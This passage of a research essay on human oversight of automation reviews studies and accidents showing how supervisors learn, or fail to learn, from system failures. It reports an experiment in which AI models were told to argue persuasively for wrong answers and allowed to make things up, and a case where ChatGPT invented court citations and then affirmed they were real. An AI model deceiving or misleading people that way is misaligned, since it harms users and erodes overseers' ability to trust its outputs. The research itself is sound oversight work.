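The prior is the share of cases the person expected the system to get right before seeing any results, and the posterior is the share they should expect afterwards. S is the weight of the prior, expressed as the number of cases the person has, in effect, already seen. When S is large, new results change their expectation only slightly.

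Suppose a supervisor expects a system to be right 90% of the time, with S = 10. One failure lowers trust from 0.90 to (10 × 0.90) / (10 + 1), or about 0.82. If 20 successes follow, trust rises to (9 + 20) / (10 + 20 + 1), or about 0.94. With S = 100, the same failure would lower trust only to about 0.89.

In this example, it takes nine successes to bring trust back to 0.90 after one failure, because (9 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.90. In general, it takes *p* / (1 − *p*) successes to offset one failure, where *p* is the prior. A system expected to be right 90% of the time needs 9 successes, and one expected to be right 99% of the time needs 99. The slow recovery that Lee and Moray observed is therefore not in itself a sign of irrationality.

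We can also use the formula to estimate when it is reasonable to give up on an algorithm. Suppose the supervisor expects to be right 75% of the time without it. After one failure, the algorithm's expected accuracy is still higher, at 82%, and after two in a row the two are equal. If S were only 2, a single failure would lower the algorithm's expected accuracy to 60%, and switching would make sense. This could excuse some people who abandon a system they hardly know, but not those of Dietvorst's participants who had watched the algorithm outperform the human.

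An overall trust figure is of little use for very reliable systems. If one output in 5,000 is seriously wrong, and the supervisor's prior carries the weight of a year's 8,800 outputs, a failure lowers trust from 99.98% to 99.97%, which wouldn't change how anyone checks. But perhaps only ten of those outputs resembled the one that failed, and trust in outputs of that kind should fall much more. Grigorev, for example, had reason to doubt his agent's work with Terraform's record, but not its code in general.

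The calculation assumes that the supervisor sees the failures. A missed failure looks like a success, so in the first example it would raise trust to 0.91 instead of lowering it to 0.82. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. After a software update, the old record is less informative, so S should shrink.

### Beliefs that do not move

Biswas and colleagues applied this standard to an experiment with 240 people, which they first reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Participants did ten trials of each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. On every trial they could answer themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for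 grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

On average, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this average combined two kinds of response. After 67.3% of trials the estimate did not move, and after 76.4% it moved by less than five points. When estimates did move, they moved about 95% as far as the formula prescribes. The 95% figure excludes the trials after which people did not change their estimates, so it doesn't measure how well people learn.

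People may have learned something even if their estimate doesn't change. With a prior of 0.90 and S = 10, one success should raise the estimate to 0.91, so a person who answers in round numbers would be right to leave the slider at 90. Others may have changed their minds by too little to bother reporting, or grown tired of adjusting a slider after each of 30 trials. People were more likely to move the slider when the result was further from what they had predicted, as one would expect if they report only larger changes.

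Rounding probably does not explain everything. Some participants never moved the slider in 30 trials, even though their results were as surprising as the others' and gave them as much reason to change their estimates. Their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's went from 31 points away to 21.

The original analysis also found that people carried their expectations from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was three or four points higher at the start of the next. The researchers treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. This seems too strict, because the same AI did all three tasks, and a system that is unreliable in one may well be unreliable in another. But here the carry-over was misleading. A person who had just watched the AI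 get 70% of the grammar questions wrong was likely to start by underrating it on pictures, where it was nearly always right.

These beliefs affected how often people let the AI answer. They did so more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves. Lee and Moray had proposed the same comparison, between trust in the machine and confidence in oneself, for the pasteurisation plant.

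### Advice that keeps being wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people had several chances to discover that an AI was unreliable. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, participants could change their answer.

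The third experiment, with 420 students, had the hardest test. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (95% confident on average). Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

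| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |

Students who found out that the model had been wrong four times learned to resist it. Nearly half of those who did not find out followed the model when it made a fifth error. The gap between 48% and 38% in the bottom row could be due to chance, so it seems that students who were not shown the answers could not tell a good model from a bad one.

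The highest figure in the table is for students who had feedback and a model that had always been right. They had correctly learned from its record that it was reliable, so two-thirds of them abandoned a correct answer because of it the first time it was wrong. A supervisor of a reliable system is in much the same position, which is the best argument for expecting a first-failure effect.

The students who had no feedback often sensed that an argument was bad. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But rejecting a bad argument did not make them trust the model less in the last conversation. They may have needed someone to confirm that they had been right to disagree. Supervisors who turn down an AI's proposal and hear nothing more about it are in the same situation.

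Even with feedback, people can know that a model is unreliable and still follow it. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student had been unsure about, and the model's advice was correct about half the time. Students who had seen the model get four out of four wrong still adopted its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% for those who had seen it get all four right. Yet the first group knew the model had often been wrong, rating how often it had said incorrect things at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 in the other group.

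Jones and colleagues found that trust in the model was high from the beginning and mostly changed by falling when people found out about errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the model proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, AI models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. By the last conversation, the AI persuaded people 90% of the time if it had always argued for the right answer and 55% if it had done so only half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

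This helps explain why researchers have found both too much trust in machines and too little. Errors reduced trust in the AI far more than trust in human advisers, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but trust in the AI started so high that people still followed it at least as often as they followed the humans.

The experiments probably exaggerate how easily an AI can mislead a supervisor, for two reasons. First, the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up, whereas most faulty software isn't designed to persuade. Second, the participants were seeking advice on puzzles and had no duty to catch the model's mistakes, although the instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong.

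### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People learn much better when they get clear feedback on many similar cases. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with the AI's confidence in that judgement. Participants said whether the AI was right and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

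The AI was right half the time. For some participants its confidence was a fair guide, while for others it was consistently too high or too low. A fourth group had an AI that was more likely to be right when it was less confident. Over 50 trials, which took about nine minutes, all four groups improved:

| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 62% | 86% |
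| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident AI had learned to discount its claims and were doing as well as those with an accurate one. The reversed signal was harder, and 44% of that group did not learn it, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups. A model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the answers suggests that these people stopped seeing high confidence as a good sign but did not conclude that it was a bad one, so they more or less ignored it.

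This is strong evidence that people can learn from an AI's errors. But the participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes, all of the same kind. The supervisor in the earlier example, who sees fewer than two serious failures a year, would need about 14 years to see 25.

### Programmers who saw their results

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real supervision. In this study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another it had a visible failure, which failed an automatic check and was pointed out in a comment. For the third it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The order varied between participants, and the instructions warned them that the check covered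 only basic functions.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions. In the first round they had found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%), and in the second they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). Dissanayake and colleagues worked out how far people had got with each defect:

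| Share of silent defects for which participants ... | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| did some checking of their own | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| checked something relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Participants checked better in the second round, though not more often. They improved most clearly at recognising defects, partly because they understood their own test results better. In the first round, they produced evidence of 15 defects but recognised only 11. In the second, they produced evidence of 20 and recognised 19.

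Some people probably did learn from seeing their mistakes, but practice with the tasks and the agent could account for part of the improvement, because no group did a second round without seeing any results. Some participants may also have learned more about the experiment than about the agent. One said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. A programmer at work has no experimenter setting traps, and might not stay so suspicious.

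Participants' confidence hardly changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence in their solutions to the silent-defect tasks at 4.17 on average in the first round and 4.09 in the second. When they missed a defect, they still gave a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. They caught almost twice as many defects in the second round, so similar confidence was better justified, but the ratings were still not a way to identify the faulty solutions.

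People were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they caught the defect (4.14) than on tasks where they missed it (3.49). They also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught it (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, as we would expect if most of it came without feedback on the defects people had missed.

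### How long renewed vigilance lasts

A failure may make people more careful for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one recalled that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, some silent defects came after a visible failure, so the researchers could see how long such an effect lasts.

On the whole, a visible failure made no difference. Participants fixed 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and 40% of those that came after it. But the timing appeared to matter. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, or 50%. When there was one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11, or 9.1%. (Together these make 13 of 35, or 37%, which does not quite match the 40% given for the same group elsewhere in the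 paper.)

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people alert and that a single success may be enough to make them relax again. They call the evidence suggestive, and it is thin. The 24 tasks came from twelve people and the 11 tasks from six. Even if we treat every task as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 29% to 71% for the 24 tasks and 0.2% to 41% for the 11.

The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Across the experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for each task's average, but they estimated those averages from the same few participants. In the group with a correct task in between, the task with the silent defect always came last in the round, when people may have been tired or in a hurry.

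If people's extra care had merely worn off, they should have gone back to fixing about 39% of defects, as they did before a visible failure, but they fixed only 9%. Most of the apparent fading therefore comes from one very poor result among six people. The 50% that they fixed immediately after a failure is not reliably higher than 39%, so it is uncertain whether the visible failure made anyone more vigilant.

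If people do relax after one success, they relax much too soon by the Bayesian standard. With a prior of 0.90 and S = 10, a supervisor's estimate would fall to 0.82 after a failure and rise only to 0.83 after the next success. Lee and Moray's operators took several runs to regain their trust, which is closer to the Bayesian result. However, a supervisor can stop making the effort to check a system long before they trust it again.

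The improvement between rounds suggests that some lessons last longer. Participants saw their results once, before the second round, and still fixed about half of the silent defects, which could come up to three tasks later. This may be because participants learned from a visible failure that the agent could make mistakes, whereas they could learn from their results that they had missed one themselves. The study can't separate this from the effect of practice, and it followed participants for only three tasks after they saw their results.

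## Whether organisations learn from accidents with supervised automation

A large organisation sees serious failures more often than a single supervisor, who may wait years for one to learn from. The supervisor in the earlier example saw 1.76 serious failures a year. A company with 500 such supervisors would see about 880 a year, and could tell all of them what each had learned. People can learn from each other's failures, as surgeons seemed to from the deaths of their colleagues' patients. An organisation can also redesign the system to prevent the failure, which a supervisor usually has no power to do.

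Three pairs of accidents show what organisations did with what they knew. In each pair, people failed to catch an error by an automated system, and later other people failed to catch a similar one. The pairs can reveal how learning goes wrong but not how often, because an organisation that learns its lesson has no second accident to investigate.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, either on an operator's order or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing three airmen.

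The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The most likely reason was that the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning to the crew.

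The Patriot crew had about one minute to work out that what their screen showed as a missile was a Tornado jet. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. They also had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that this left them with only one way to identify the Tornado. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. US investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

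Some of this was already known. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Army psychologist John Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about the risks of automating air defence. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that he urged caution about Patriot's automatic mode without success, despite reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War.

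Commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor found the F/A-18 instead.

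That account is Hawley's and draws on his work for the Army after the shootdowns. He thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that official investigators instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. On either account, commanders had added a human check, and it failed its first serious test.

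Trusting the system was a reasonable policy against heavy missile attacks, but this war had few enemy missiles and many coalition flights. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If Patriot had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

The shootdowns came less than two weeks apart, which left the Army little time to learn from the first, so what happened afterwards is more informative. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, and the Army began training crews on cases like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. But Hawley writes that training did not become much longer and that crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in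 tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no figures, so we cannot tell whether the errors became rarer.

Patriot officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The Army admitted this in a briefing, and said the officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003).

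### Two 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was close to stalling, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157.

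Boeing had counted on pilots to catch such a malfunction by noticing that the horizontal tail was moving when it should not, and then to cut power to its motor with two switches. The US House transportation committee, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions, it simulated the tail's movement but not the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a failed sensor also sets off.

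Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew the main facts within days of the Lion Air crash. They sent pilots instructions to use the two switches, and Boeing began to rewrite the software while the aircraft kept flying. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, told a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had estimated the risk about a month after the crash. Without a fix, it expected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly within ten seconds. Those figures imply about 1,500 malfunctions. If only 90 crews in 100 had responded correctly, the same malfunctions would have caused about 150 crashes, so the estimate depended heavily on a rate of correct responses for which there was little evidence.

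The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. By then MCAS had pushed the nose down, and with the motor off they had to move the tail back by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. Flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, including their failure to control the speed. The criticism is fair, but the pilots had to carry out several steps quickly and correctly while a stall warning shook the controls.

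Boeing and the FAA had therefore learned what was wrong and passed it on, and the crew had apparently remembered it. The instructions were not enough because they left the same software in place and relied on crews to counteract it in time. After the Ethiopian crash, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. It returned to service from late 2020 with software that compares two sensors and acts only once per event, and new simulator training for pilots.

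### Two Teslas and two trucks

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot hit and passed under a truck that was turning across the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. A nearly identical crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. In both crashes, the truck driver failed to give way, and neither Autopilot nor the Tesla's driver braked.

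In the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB found that the car had displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, blamed the truck driver's failure to yield, the car driver's over-reliance on automation, and Autopilot's design, which let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

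Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and other roads with controlled access, where trucks do not cross in front of traffic. But drivers could turn it on wherever the car detected adequate lane markings. The NTSB therefore recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention. Five other carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing in response. Tesla never formally answered, and in a later investigation it argued that the driver decides where Autopilot is suitable. The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, said it had no plans to check whether manufacturers had built in such restrictions.

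Tesla did change the warnings in September 2016. On the Williston car, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 mph. The update shortened that wait and locked drivers out of Autosteer after three warnings. Tesla's chief executive said the update would probably have prevented the Williston death, according to Fortune (2017). This is plausible, because a driver who triggered seven warnings would probably have been locked out before the crash.

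Tesla's new warnings could not help in the Delray Beach crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the driver turned on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact and that the car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At his speed of 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds. The warnings addressed the case of a driver who ignores the road for minutes, but a driver can hit a truck after looking away for a few seconds. The restriction that the NTSB had asked for would have prevented him from using Autosteer on that road.

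It is less certain that automation caused this driver's inattention. The NTSB inferred from his failure to steer or brake that he relied too much on Autopilot, but people also hit crossing trucks in ordinary cars. His wife said he was vigilant when he used Autopilot. He had not made the Williston driver's mistake himself, so he could have learned from it only through Tesla, regulators or the news.

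Tesla and NHTSA later took larger steps. NHTSA found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 14 deaths, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and checks, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA concluded that the original warnings and checks had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that NHTSA found crashes in cars that already had the recall update.

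Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly on. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is more capable than Autopilot and also needs supervision. To know whether the risk has fallen, we would need to compare fatal crashes per mile driven with each system before and after the recall.

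### Reason's argument

In *Human error: models and management* (2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasted two ways of responding to an error. Managers can treat it as a personal failing and retrain, warn or discipline whoever made it, or they can look for the conditions that made it likely, such as a confusing display, a shortage of staff or training that left something out. Reason called these latent conditions, because they may exist for years before someone's slip combines with them to cause an accident. He argued that the same circumstances tend to provoke the same errors in different people. If so, warning or replacing the person does little to stop the error from happening again.

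An investigator could easily make this argument fit any two similar accidents, because they always have something in common that the investigator can call the cause. Dekker objects to the idea of complacency on much the same grounds. A fairer test is whether anyone had identified the shared condition before the second accident.

People had warned of the danger in all three cases. Hawley warned about automated air defence 11 years before the shootdowns. The FAA forecast more MCAS crashes if Boeing did not fix the software. The NTSB asked Tesla to keep Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic 18 months before the Delray Beach crash. There is also some evidence that changing the 737 MAX's software helped, because crashes of this kind stopped afterwards. But pilots had also received better training by then and knew about MCAS, so the new software may not be the only reason.

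The Patriot shootdowns are a less clear case. A failed transponder contributed to the loss of the Tornado, while radar interference led to the loss of the F/A-18. The British recommendation to warn aircrew whenever their transponders fail was sensible, but it would not have saved the F/A-18's pilot. The shootdowns shared more general features: an automatic firing mode, crews who had learned to trust it, and little information about which aircraft were nearby.

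Changing the conditions can also go wrong, as it did with the launchers. Putting them on standby was the sort of change Reason favoured, since it did not depend on anyone being more careful. But it created a new danger, because an order to get ready was also an order to fire. Even effective changes can have drawbacks. The Air Force's ban on firing without permission prevented further shootdowns. But in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, though luckily Iraq fired no more of them.

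Conditions also do not fully determine the outcome. On 28 October 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew worked out that they should turn off the motor that moved the tail.

### When a near miss looks like a success

What the crew learned on that flight could have saved the people on the next one. Indonesian investigators found that the captain recorded some of the faulty readings in the maintenance log, but not the continuous stall warning or his use of the switches. Engineers dealt with the symptoms he had listed, tested the aircraft and returned it to service. The next crew took off without knowing what the previous crew had done to survive.

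In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) studied why people learn so little from near misses. They asked people to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. People rated the manager about as highly when luck prevented failure as when the mission succeeded, and much lower when it failed.

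In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley found that these people knew the odds of damage but felt less worried about them.

A near miss shows both that a danger arose and that it did no harm, so feeling somewhat safer afterwards is not always a mistake. Suppose an airline believes that a certain sensor fault occurs once in a million flights and that crews fail to handle it 10% of the time, causing one crash in 10 million flights. The fault then occurs within 100,000 flights, and the crew handles it. The airline can now lower its estimate of the crews' failure rate slightly, to 9%. But if it also assumes that the fault occurs once in 100,000 flights, it should expect a crash about once in 1.1 million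 flights, nine times as often as before. An airline that considers only the safe landing will wrongly lower its estimate of the risk.

One event is weak evidence for a new estimate, so a careful airline would raise its estimate by less than that. In the opposite situation, people already know that the danger is common but have been lucky several times. If a practice has a 10% chance of causing an accident each time, the chance of doing it seven times in a row without an accident is 48%.

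Supervisors can often learn the most from near misses, because these happen more often than accidents. Grigorev had one when he stopped his coding agent from creating a hundred unwanted resources. Patriot crews had several in the 1991 Gulf War, but Hawley recalls that the Army congratulated itself on the system afterwards.

### How airlines became safer

Aviation as a whole has become much safer. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of dying in an accident or attack on a commercial flight. It fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The later risk was about 39 times lower, even though both 737 MAX crashes happened in those years.

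Aviation has made deliberate efforts to learn from accidents and near misses. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. In 1976, NASA began running a national scheme for the FAA in which pilots and controllers can report their mistakes in confidence. The FAA usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

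The fall in deaths doesn't show how much such learning contributed. Jet engines became more reliable over the same decades, and manufacturers added devices that warn pilots about high ground and other aircraft. Automation also prevented many accidents. One could count these changes as learning by the industry, since engineers designed much of this equipment in response to crashes. But this differs from pilots becoming better at catching the autopilot's errors, and the accident rate would fall even if pilots never improved at that.

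In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan tried to isolate learning by comparing accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past problems had varied causes later had fewer accidents than those whose problems had similar causes. They argue that varied causes force people to investigate more deeply, while similar ones encourage simple answers such as blaming the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Generalist airlines seemed to learn more from other companies' experience and from better technology.

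In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch satellites improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found the reverse in individuals. The difference makes sense, because nobody can ignore a lost rocket, and people whose job is to find the cause investigate it at length.

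However, Madsen and Desai used the method that Bennett and Snyder criticised for making failures look helpful even when they are not. Some of the learning in the rocket data may be real, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) combined the two lines of research in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. Using records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. This matches the laboratory results and is a problem for supervised automation, where a system may make an error without any visible sign and a near miss may look like normal operation.

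### Lawyers and invented citations

Airlines have regulators, investigators and a shared reporting scheme. Studying a profession that mostly lacks these is one way to test whether people learn just by hearing about other people's mistakes.

In 2023, two New York lawyers in the case of *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that cited six nonexistent court decisions. One of them had asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it had made them up. He had also asked it whether the cases were real, and accepted its answer that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and newspapers around the world covered the story. The lesson was simply to check that a case exists by looking it up in a legal database, which takes a minute or two.

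Lawyers went on making the same mistake. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had about 120 entries in May 2025 and more than 500 that November, an increase of about two a day. The list includes many people who represented themselves and may never have heard of the New York case.

Some lawyers repeated the error after being caught. In *Ader v. Ader* (2025), a New York judge found invented citations in a lawyer's brief. When the other side asked for sanctions, the lawyer opposed the request with a document that contained more invented citations. He partly blamed colleagues whose work he had not properly checked. He had already received prompt, clear and embarrassing feedback on this error, so a lack of feedback can't explain why he repeated it. But we should not generalise from him, because a lawyer who learned his lesson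 would appear on the list only once.

The growth of the list does not prove that the profession failed to learn, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown. In surveys by the American Bar Association, 11% of lawyers said they used it in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Those figures don't show how many documents each lawyer wrote with it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI-assisted briefs contained invented cases one year, and 500 of 100,000 did two years later. The number of bad briefs would have risen fivefold while their share fell from 1% to 0.5%.

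Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more suspicious, so they probably catch more of the invented citations that reach a court. That would make the list grow even if lawyers were filing no more invented citations than before. A falling share, though, would not prove that lawyers had become more careful, because newer AI tools that search real databases may invent fewer cases.

A researcher could settle much of this by taking random samples of briefs from each year and looking up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. To tell whether lawyers had become more careful or the software had improved, the researcher would also need the AI's original drafts. If the share of invented citations that lawyers removed before filing rose from year to year, they would be learning.

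## Training and design that help supervisors catch failures

Most supervisors have heard that their system can fail, but a warning alone may do little, as the lawyers' invented citations suggest. Skitka's group warned students not to trust their automated aid completely, according to Aviation Today (2000), but those students still missed far more events than students who had no aid. Researchers have tested several other ways of getting people to check, and some work.

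### Failures during training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment with the simulated life-support system also tested whether experiencing an aid's failures helps more than only hearing about them. The aid announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all participants that the aid could be wrong, and showed half of them some wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the other half did, but still not thoroughly enough to verify them.

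*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a companion experiment with missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. The researchers gave 23 engineering students the same warning and an hour of training with ten faults. For about half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last. The table shows how many students overlooked the faults the aid missed.

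| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people, but the difference in the top row is too large to put down to chance. It is also a clear example of a first-failure effect, since students who had only heard the warning mostly overlooked the first missed alarm, then did almost as well as the others on the second. Training with failures seems to have let the other students have that first experience where it did no harm. The second missed alarm came only three faults after the first, so the experiment doesn't show how long either group would have stayed alert.

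The extra vigilance required about a third more checking, nearly all of it when nothing was wrong. While the aid reported no problem, students who had experienced missed alarms called up about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 in the other group.

### Lessons that do not carry over

Practice with missed alarms did not help students reject the aid's wrong diagnosis. About 17 of the 23 followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. An earlier analysis by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found that training did not carry over in the other direction either, since people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training did not check the readings any more often while the aid was silent.

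In the experiment with wrong diagnoses in training, only 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the test, compared with 74% in the companion experiment. The training can't fully explain the difference. The 21% was five of 24 people, and even if all five were in the half who had only heard the warning, about 42% of that half would have followed the wrong diagnosis, still well below 74%. The later diagnosis may have been harder to check.

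Researchers on warning systems distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (taking no precautions when there is no alarm). Missed alarms gave the students a reason to rely less on the aid's silence, but no direct reason to doubt what it told them when it raised an alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people can tell apart functions of different reliability within one system. Judging each function separately is good calibration if the functions fail independently, but it is a problem if the supervisor has seen only one of the ways the system fails.

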